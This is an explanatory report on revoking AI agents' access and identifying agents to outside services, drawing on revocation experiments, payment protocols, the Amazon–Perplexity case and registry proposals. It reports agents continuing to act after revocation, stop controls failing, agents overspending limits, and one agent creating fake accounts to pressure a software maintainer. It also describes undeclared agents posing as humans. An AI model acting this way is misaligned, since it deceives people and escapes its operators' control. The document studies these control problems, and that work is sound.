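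An issuer could send a CAEP "session revoked" notice when the hotel cancels its agent's access. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", though it isn't specific to AI. A notice can include a reason written for the user, in several languages. A similar explanation would have helped Mac users who found ChatGPT in the Trash in May 2026. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that products need to exchange these notices.

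The standards cover how a revocation gets from the sender to the receiver. In a large system, the receiver may be a server that has to forward the revocation to several gateways, and the sender can't see whether the server did so.

### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages, numbered from C0.

| Stage | What has happened |
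|---|---|
| C0: issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1: queued | The sender has stored a signed notice for delivery |
| C2: acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery |
| C3: persisted | The receiver has checked the notice and stored it durably |
| C4: gateway enforced | Every gateway concerned has blocked the access and returned a receipt |
| C5: effect prevented | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

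In the experiment, a revocation counts as complete only if it has reached C0, C4 and C5. The stages in between show progress, but someone who sees only those stages can't tell whether the revocation worked. For example, the receiver could store the same notice in two cases. In the first, it forwards the notice to all its gateways. In the second, it fails to reach one gateway, which then accepts another order. The records up to C3 are identical, so a rule based only on them gives the same answer in both cases, and "complete" would be wrong in the second.

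The same records could help settle who is responsible. Suppose the hotel cancelled the agent's access at 10:00, the supplier's receiver acknowledged the notice at 10:01, and the supplier's gateway accepted a $7,000 order at 10:10. The supplier would have to explain why its gateway accepted an order nine minutes after the notice was acknowledged. Without the acknowledgement, the supplier could argue that the notice never arrived.

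### The 16-host experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang built a system on 16 rented cloud servers to see how much C3 and C4 could differ. Eight of the servers were tool gateways. The issuer, an open-source login system called Keycloak, ran on one server and kept its database on another. Two more servers were receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. Two carried out the agents' actions by creating files or adding rows to a database. The last two generated the calls and introduced the fault.

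The researchers used 225 calls derived from a public benchmark for agents. They didn't replay the original actions, but gave each call a simple, reversible effect that they could count. They then ran three phases:

1. In the normal phase, they revoked access, let both receivers forward the notice, and made the 225 calls.
2. In the fault phase, they did the same but blocked the connection from receiver B to its four gateways. Everything else kept working, including B's connection to Keycloak.
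3. In the recovery phase, they restored the connection, waited for B's gateways to confirm the block, and made the calls again.

The gateways denied every call in the normal and recovery phases. In the fault phase, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them (49.78% of the 225), and all of them took effect. Receiver A's gateways denied the other 113. The researchers ran this sequence 30 times, alternating the order of the normal and fault phases, then repeated all 30 rounds on a second set of 16 servers. The counts were the same every time.

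The 49.78% follows from the fault the researchers chose and is not a failure rate in the field. They cut off four of the eight gateways, and those four handled 112 calls. They predicted the figure before running the experiment. If they had cut off only one of B's gateways, 28 calls (12%) would have gone through, and if they had cut off all eight, every call would have. For the same reason, the 60 rounds aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence about real systems. The experiment shows that a revocation can look delivered at every point the issuer can see while half the gateways fail to enforce it. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

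The researchers repeated the test on a single machine, with different policy software and a different tool for introducing the fault. The stale half of the system again allowed 112 calls. This makes it unlikely that a quirk in their gateway code caused the result, although they still wrote the software connecting the parts.

A second delivery route wouldn't necessarily have helped. In a related test, one receiver successfully collected its notices by polling. But once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipts, or from a separate record that the gateways can read directly.

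### A live agent keeps going

The 225 calls followed a fixed list, but a real agent chooses its next call after seeing the result of the last one. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore also tested an existing benchmark agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly small model. The agent attempted ten tasks involving files and databases, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call finished, before it received the result.

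| | Normal delivery | Notice stored but not forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Resulting changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer than two further calls per run, on average, when the gateways refused it, and about 19 when they didn't. An agent tends to stop when it is refused and carry on when it gets answers, so the number of calls itself depended on whether the revocation worked. That makes it wrong to read the table as 31 failures against 344. Many of the 344 calls probably only read data, since they produced 145 changes.

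The agent passed the benchmark's own checker in only four of the 60 runs, which included runs where nobody revoked anything. But an agent can do damage without completing its task, and an incompetent one with stale access may make more unwanted changes than a competent one. The test used one model and ten tasks, so it can't show how current agents would behave.

### Two predictions that failed

Liu, Yu and Zhang also looked for a better way to deliver revocations, but reported that the results fell short of their targets. They set limits on cost and performance, then simulated ten methods on 1,000 gateways. One method pushed each notice directly and added an independent repair route for gateways that missed it. Another had the gateways regularly check a signed log.

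| | Push with repair | Polling a log |
|---|---|---|
| Stale calls per gateway, 20% of gateways cut off from the operator's notices | 0.877 | 50.549 |
| Messages per gateway | 8.001 | 6.001 |
| Stale calls per gateway, 50% cut off | 1.663 | 50.549 |
| Messages per gateway | 9.501 | 6.001 |

The limit was 8.1 messages per gateway, so push with repair passed in the first case and failed in the second. It isn't a reliable winner by the researchers' own rules. Their limit may not suit everyone. A company whose agents spend money would probably rather send three or four extra messages than let through about 49 extra calls at every gateway.

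The other failure concerned workload. The researchers had predicted that an allocation based on risk would beat a uniform one by at least 30% on two measures of harm. In 204 benchmark runs, it came out slightly worse. The difference on the main measure was 0.0875, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2820 to 0.5341, so the data don't show that the risk-based allocation is worse.

They also wrote a program that declares a revocation complete only after every gateway has returned a receipt and the observation period has passed without a forbidden action. The program classified all eight test cases correctly. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared seven complete, and one that stopped at C4 got five wrong. Since the researchers designed both the program and the cases, the results show that the rule works as intended, but not that it would catch every failure in a company's systems.

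### How long a token should last

A short token lifetime limits the damage when a notice goes missing. Receiver B's failure would matter only until the token expired, if its gateways enforced expiry and the issuer refused to renew the token.

If an agent makes 10 calls a minute and somebody revokes its access just after it receives a 60-minute token, gateways that check only the token's expiry time will let it make up to 600 more calls. With a five-minute token, the maximum is 50. If revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the averages are 300 and 25.

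Shorter-lived tokens put more load on the issuer and make everyone depend on it more. The next table assumes 10,000 such agents that renew their tokens only at expiry, with renewals spread evenly over time. In the last column, the gateways check every call with the issuer and refuse the call if the issuer doesn't respond.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token | Check on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
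| Most calls one agent can make after revocation | 600 | 50 | None, once the issuer records it |
| Requests to the issuer per second | 2.8 | 33 | 1,667 |
| Agents stopped during a 12-minute issuer outage | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000, immediately |

If agents renew halfway through each token's lifetime, a 60-minute token always has at least 30 minutes left, so a 12-minute outage stops no agents. With five-minute tokens, all 10,000 agents still stop because their tokens expire before the outage ends. The gateways could let calls through when the issuer doesn't respond, but then they would have the same weakness as browsers that fail open.

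In their simulation, Liu, Yu and Zhang found a similar tradeoff. Checking every call took 600 messages per gateway, compared with about eight for push with repair. The version that failed closed blocked 20% of legitimate access when a fifth of the gateways were cut off.

A five-minute lifetime seems sensible for routine calls, combined with pushed notices so that most revocations take effect sooner. But the hotel's agent spent $14,000 in only two calls, so a gateway should check every order with the issuer, even if this means that an outage delays some furniture orders.

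South suggests limiting the number of operations instead of the time, since a fast agent can do a lot in five minutes. A token for two orders would stop the agent after two, however quickly it placed them. The limit has to cover the whole task, though. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent reserve part of a shared allowance before it acts, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. This would have prevented the hotel's $4,000 overspend if two instances caused it, because the first order would have reserved $7,000 and left only $3,000 for the second.

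### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Expiry works less well for long jobs. South's example is an agent that onboards a new employee over several days or weeks, ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. A token tied to a manager's login session would expire long before the agent finished. South concludes that the agent needs a lasting identity of its own, which it can use to get new tokens. That identity would be much more useful to a thief than any one token, and a company that wanted to stop the agent would have to withdraw the identity as well.

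Work can also continue without a valid token. Suppose that on Monday the purchasing agent schedules an order for Friday, using a token that expires on Monday afternoon. If the supplier's system checks the token only when it accepts the job, the order will still go out on Friday. Zhu and Wang list other places where authority can persist, including message queues, reservations and tokens derived from the original. Revoking the original token or shutting down the agent's program may not remove that authority.

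Sending a cancellation request may not be enough either. The MCP and A2A protocols both let an agent or its operator ask for a task to be cancelled, but Zhu and Wang point out that neither guarantees the underlying work has stopped. In their small test, an action that was already scheduled still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew the authority centrally. The action failed when they also set the service carrying it out to reject anything under the old grant.

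The researchers propose a certificate to show that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause new actions. Every service involved has to block the grant and account for any work already in progress. If one service can't show what it has pending, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. That result is accurate, but a company whose agents use many outside services may get it often. The hotel could avoid some of these cases by requiring suppliers to check the agent's authority again when an order goes out.

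### Stopping is not undoing

Even the controls inside an agent's own software can be slow to take effect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used toolkits for building agents, known as agent frameworks, and found that no framework's stop controls fully worked as implied. Some actions took effect after the user had cancelled a run or after the software reported a timeout. Khan also collected 13 publicly reported incidents, which support the findings about cancellation and about actions that ran twice. A separate gate that every action had to pass through blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. The gate can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

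Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel an order it has already sent. The supplier has to do that, and may be unable to. Sometimes nobody on the hotel's side knows whether the order went through, because the connection failed before the supplier replied. Revocation stops the agent from trying again, but the procurement firm still has to ask the supplier what happened, and until it hears back it should treat the $7,000 as spent. If it released the money to another agent too early, the hotel could end up with two sets of chairs.

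A supplier can refund a payment or take back furniture, perhaps for a fee. Zhou and Zhang call such steps compensation because they make up for an action without reversing it. Disclosure is harder to remedy. If the agent had sent the hotel's guest list to the wrong company, revoking the agent's access would protect future lists, but the company would still have the one it received.

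## Identifying agents to strangers: signed requests, issuers and registries

A company can require its own agents to carry a credential and shut out any agent without one, but it has no such power over other people's agents. When the hotel's purchasing agent contacts a new supplier, the supplier has not issued the agent's credentials, has no record of its past behaviour and may not know it is dealing with an agent.

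Booth and colleagues left agents like this out of NIST's first project because a company has more control over agents in its own systems, though they said later work could cover agents that deal with the public. Their concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST followed the paper's questions with a set of principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). These principles can help a company manage its own agents, but a supplier can't make a stranger follow them.

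### Signing each request

A web request usually includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Nobody verifies the string, so a developer can make an agent's string identical to an ordinary browser's. Engineers working through the IETF, the internet standards body, have been developing a signed alternative called Web Bot Auth. It works in four steps:

1. The company running the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own web domain.
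2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a few facts about the request, including which site it is contacting, when it made the signature and when the signature expires. It sends the signature with the request and can include the address of the published key.
3. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature, the site name and the times.
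4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

As with DPoP messages, a copied signature is of little use to a thief because it works at only one site and soon expires. But the signature doesn't have to cover the contents of an order, so it could help the supplier prove who contacted it without proving that the agent asked for 20 chairs.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, announced in August 2025 that it would recognise signed agents. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations adopt markers like Web Bot Auth even where websites don't enforce them.

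A website that checks Browserbase's signature learns that the request came through Browserbase, but the signature alone doesn't identify the customer renting the browser. Even if the procurement firm signed requests with its own key, the supplier would learn only the firm's domain name, and anyone can register a domain for about $10, often without publishing their own name. The main benefit of signing is that the supplier can tell that today's request came from the same domain as last month's and can block that domain if an order goes badly.

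### Signing the purchase

Payment companies need to know whether the customer agreed to a purchase, which a signed web request can't show. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which the customer signs a "mandate". In the original design, if the customer is present, the shop signs the basket and its price, and the customer then signs to approve them. If the customer is away, they sign advance instructions specifying what the agent may buy, under what limits and until when. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part.

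Visa introduced its own system for verifying shopping agents, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*.

The table compares what a website or shop can learn from each kind of evidence.

| | Software | Operator | Instance | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Yes, if honest | No | No | No |
| Signed web request | Sometimes | Usually, by domain name | Only if each instance has its own key | No |
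| Signed purchase mandate | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, by a key |

A mandate would have helped in the hotel's dispute, because the hotel would have signed the $10,000 limit. It might not have prevented the overspend, since a system that checked the two orders separately could have accepted both.

In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) address this problem. In their design, the payment system reserves the money from a shared budget, as Zhou and Zhang recommend, then issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The credential includes a hash of details such as the payee and the amount, so it won't work if somebody changes them after a person has approved the payment. They also point out that an agent's signature can be valid after its sponsor has lost the authority to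 spend. The same can happen with a finance director's signature, since a bank may not know that the company has changed the director's limits. ChainIT sells this kind of system, but the weaknesses it describes are real.

### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

Signatures identify an agent only if its developer wants it identified. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows why a developer might not want this.

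Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of a page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, without a user-agent string that would let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon managed to block the agent.

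Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, after indicating that the decision was close. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. The appeals court suspended the injunction during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

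The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers directed the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. The court decided that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access, and Smith wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

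The decision may not protect every undeclared agent. Smith noted that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. But the procurement firm runs the hotel's agent on its own servers, which contact the supplier directly, so a court might well decide that the firm accessed the supplier's computers. The decision also doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and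 accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The appeals court had ruled only on the injunction, so the lawsuit was still undecided.

The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, and had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, so a determined website operator can detect at least some undeclared agents.

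Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can refuse them, which gives their developers a good reason not to comply. Suppose 300 of 1,000 shops refuse every agent that identifies itself, and each has a 20% chance of detecting and refusing one that doesn't. An agent that identifies itself can use 700 shops, while one that doesn't can use about 940. Developers would gain from identifying their agents only if the other 700 shops offered something in return. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) suggests that they could, since a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent may be able to provide information and complete the sale more efficiently.

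### IDs, delegations and registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs that would tell a stranger much more than a domain name does. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID. The ID would lead to information about that instance and others of the same kind, much as an aircraft's identity can lead to records of both the plane and its model. An investigator would know whom to question after an incident, and anyone affected by a malfunctioning agent would know whom to ask to shut it down. In the hotel's case, the IDs would show whether one instance or two had placed the orders. But if the procurement firm issued the IDs itself, the supplier would have to trust the firm not to reuse or invent them.

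South, Marro and colleagues added the principal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended existing login standards to use three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. They also suggested translating limits written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. This would have moved the hotel's $10,000 limit out of the model's instructions and into a system that could refuse an order. Of the designs so far, theirs best combines attribution with authority, but the supplier has to trust the login provider that identified the hotel.

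Decentralised credentials would reduce dependence on any one provider. An agent's owner creates an identifier from a public key, so no central registrar has to assign it. Other organisations can then issue signed claims about the agent, called verifiable credentials, such as a claim that a particular company owns it. A shared registry, often a blockchain, stores the identifiers and records revocations.

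In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine an identifier of this kind with a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour over time and a delegation from a responsible human. The behavioural record should help show whether somebody has swapped the model while keeping the credential, although Zhou's replay tests suggest that detecting a swap would be much harder for models with variable outputs. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so an identifier alone shows very little, and the supplier needs a credible link to the human or company behind it.

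A registry could let the supplier look up that link. One draft submitted to the IETF would create a hierarchy of registries and a standard identity document for agents. Reid and colleagues report that Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that several institutions would run together, with reputation signals such as an agent's accuracy and number of incidents. They warn that agents could corrupt these signals by praising one another or making false complaints, and that no operator would be responsible for the resulting score.

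A registry for agents would probably work better if it listed operators rather than individual instances, much as Google's Android register lists developers. This is because a busy operator could create and retire thousands of instances in a day. The operator could keep its own timestamped list of instances and produce it after an incident.

### The missing issuer

The technical standards for decentralised credentials are fairly mature, but Reid and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that "no widely trusted issuer exists to make agent credentials meaningful". Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but they have no incentive to vouch for agents they don't control. People who run open-source agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

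Intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government similarly had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically and for free. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the role.

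An issuer that wanted to make agents accountable would have a harder job than Let's Encrypt, which only has to check that an applicant controls a domain. Software can do that in seconds. The issuer would have to check which person or company was responsible for each agent, as the certificate authorities (CAs) for Windows software are supposed to do. Those CAs charge for the work and still issued many certificates under false identities, so a free issuer with millions of agents to check might do worse.

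An issuer could offer different credentials for different purposes. A cheap, automatic one might show only that an agent belongs to a particular domain, which is enough for reading a catalogue. A more expensive one, backed by company records and a human check, could be necessary for a $7,000 order on credit. The supplier would need to know which kind it had received, since both would have valid signatures.

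### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to impose a general duty to register agents or identify them to the websites they visit. The closest existing rules protect people, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that companies providing AI systems meant to interact directly with people make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This requirement could apply if the procurement firm's agent negotiated with a salesperson, but not if it filled in an order form.

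US senator Mark Warner has suggested, in a discussion draft with no legal force, that the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents, according to Forkast. The draft would also require agents with access to sensitive data to act somewhat like fiduciaries, who have to put their clients' interests first.

Without a duty to identify agents, Amazon has had to rely on hacking law and its own conditions of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Lawmakers could avoid some of the difficulty with a narrow duty to declare agents, which need not make it a crime to use an agent on a site that objects. They would still have to decide whether the site could turn away a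 declared agent.

### Tracking the people behind agents

If every agent carried a permanent ID linked to its principal, websites could combine their records and learn a great deal about that person. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal the condition, the budget and the interview, while a browsing history might show only that the person looked at several airlines.

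She doubts that every service needs to know who the principal is. Before accepting an order, a shop needs proof that the agent has authority to place it, but not necessarily the name of the person who gave that authority. Many sites may not need to identify the agent at all.

As a compromise, each agent could have a different identifier at every site, while the issuer keeps a confidential record of which identifiers belong to the same principal. Shops would find it much harder to link their records about a principal, but they could still report a fraudulent purchase to the issuer, which could reveal the principal's name under a court order. However, the issuer's database would be very sensitive, and a thief or a government might want all of it. The privacy risk is probably worth taking for large purchases on credit, but not for reading a public web page.

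### Who gets shut out

Small developers could lose access if websites accept only agents from a short list of approved companies. Suppose verification costs $500 a year. A company with 50,000 users would pay one cent per user, while a hobbyist with 20 users would pay $25 per user. The hobbyist might also have to apply separately to several companies that handle payments or filter traffic, each with its own rules.

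The companies that write the lists may also compete with the applicants. Amazon, for example, launched its own agents in 2025. According to Jones Day, Perplexity has argued that Amazon's lawsuit is meant to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more expensive goods. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop has a legitimate interest in knowing who is using its customers' accounts, but if it can reject any agent, it can reject those that find customers a better price elsewhere.

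A free basic credential would help small developers, and so would requiring issuers to explain refusals and allow appeals, but neither measure would require shops to accept the credential.

### Cheap new names

An operator who loses one identity can come back under another. One party can also pose as many, for instance to give itself good reviews, which Reid and colleagues call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Some people may have had good reasons to run that many, but a site that counted each agent as a separate customer would have greatly overestimated how many customers it had.

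Revoking an identity does little good if a new one is cheap, as with Shlayer's developer accounts. Suppose a dishonest operator makes $400 from each fraud before a supplier blocks its domain, and a new domain costs $10. The operator nets $390 each time. If it also had to put down a $1,000 deposit, which the supplier could claim after a fraud, it would lose $610. An honest operator would get the deposit back, though a small developer might not be able to afford it.

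Issuers could instead limit each person to one root credential and tie all of that person's agents to it. Reid and colleagues note that the usual ways of checking that someone is a unique person, such as official documents, phone numbers and credit cards, don't scale easily. Criminals can also use other people's documents, as Fox Tempest probably did to get its signing certificates from Microsoft.

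Reputation is another possible defence, since a supplier could offer credit only to agents with a long record of good orders. This gives established operators something to lose, but makes it harder for honest newcomers to get credit. Reputations can also be inflated, because Reid and colleagues report that language models tend to overweight praise and underweight criticism when summarising other agents' experiences.

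### Agents that show no credential

An agent can also avoid all these checks by posing as a person. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that, during a test that July, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

A website can set up a separate entrance for agents, but it can't make them use it. Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the page meant for humans, and that agents increasingly solve the puzzles designed to keep them out. If websites responded by asking everyone for proof of identity, people would lose their anonymity because of other people's agents.

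It is more realistic to require the credential only for risky actions. The supplier could let anyone look at chairs, require payment in advance from unknown customers, and offer 30 days' credit only to verified companies. It then wouldn't matter much whether an unknown customer was a person or an agent, because the supplier would be paid before shipping. This works less well for activities that are normally free and open, such as posting a comment or contributing to a software project, because even a small fee or deposit would drive many people away.

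### From a name to a consequence

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but a name is only the first step in establishing liability. If the hotel's agent ordered $4,000 of made-to-measure furniture and the procurement firm refused to pay, the supplier would need a legal person to bring a claim against, a rule that made that person liable, and a forum that could make them pay.

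SpruceID, a digital identity company, argues that every agent's identifier should be traceable through its chain of delegation to a responsible legal person. The agent itself can't be that person. An issuer can check that a company exists, who its directors are and where it is registered. The issuer should also check whether the company can pay, as Authenticode's designers proposed in the 1990s. A new firm with no money would pass an identity check and still leave the supplier with the loss, unless it had insurance or had paid a deposit.

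Liability depends on the contract and on general law, because governments have made few rules for agents. One exception, a California law in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured party still has to prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it. A signed mandate could show whether the hotel had authorised the order. If it had, the hotel should probably pay. If the agent had gone beyond the mandate, the supplier would have a stronger claim against the procurement firm, provided the contract or the law made the firm responsible for its agent's mistakes.

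The forum has to be affordable as well as powerful. The supplier won't spend $15,000 suing a foreign company to recover $4,000, however well it can prove who placed the order. At a local tribunal that charges $200, a claim with a 70% chance of recovering the full amount is worth $2,600 on average after the fee.

A private marketplace can be a cheaper place to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The companies can use the marketplace's dispute process, and a cooling-off period could have let the buyer cancel before the sale became final. On the open internet, two companies that have never dealt with each other may have no marketplace to complain to.

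Card networks probably come closest to providing all three parts for strangers. A bank has checked the cardholder's identity, the network's rules determine who absorbs a disputed charge, and the dispute process can take money back without a lawsuit. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard has offered agent payments in Australia since January 2026 to holders of some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. The merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. But card networks can help only when there is a payment to reverse, so they wouldn't help a supplier whose website went down because an agent checked a price a million times.
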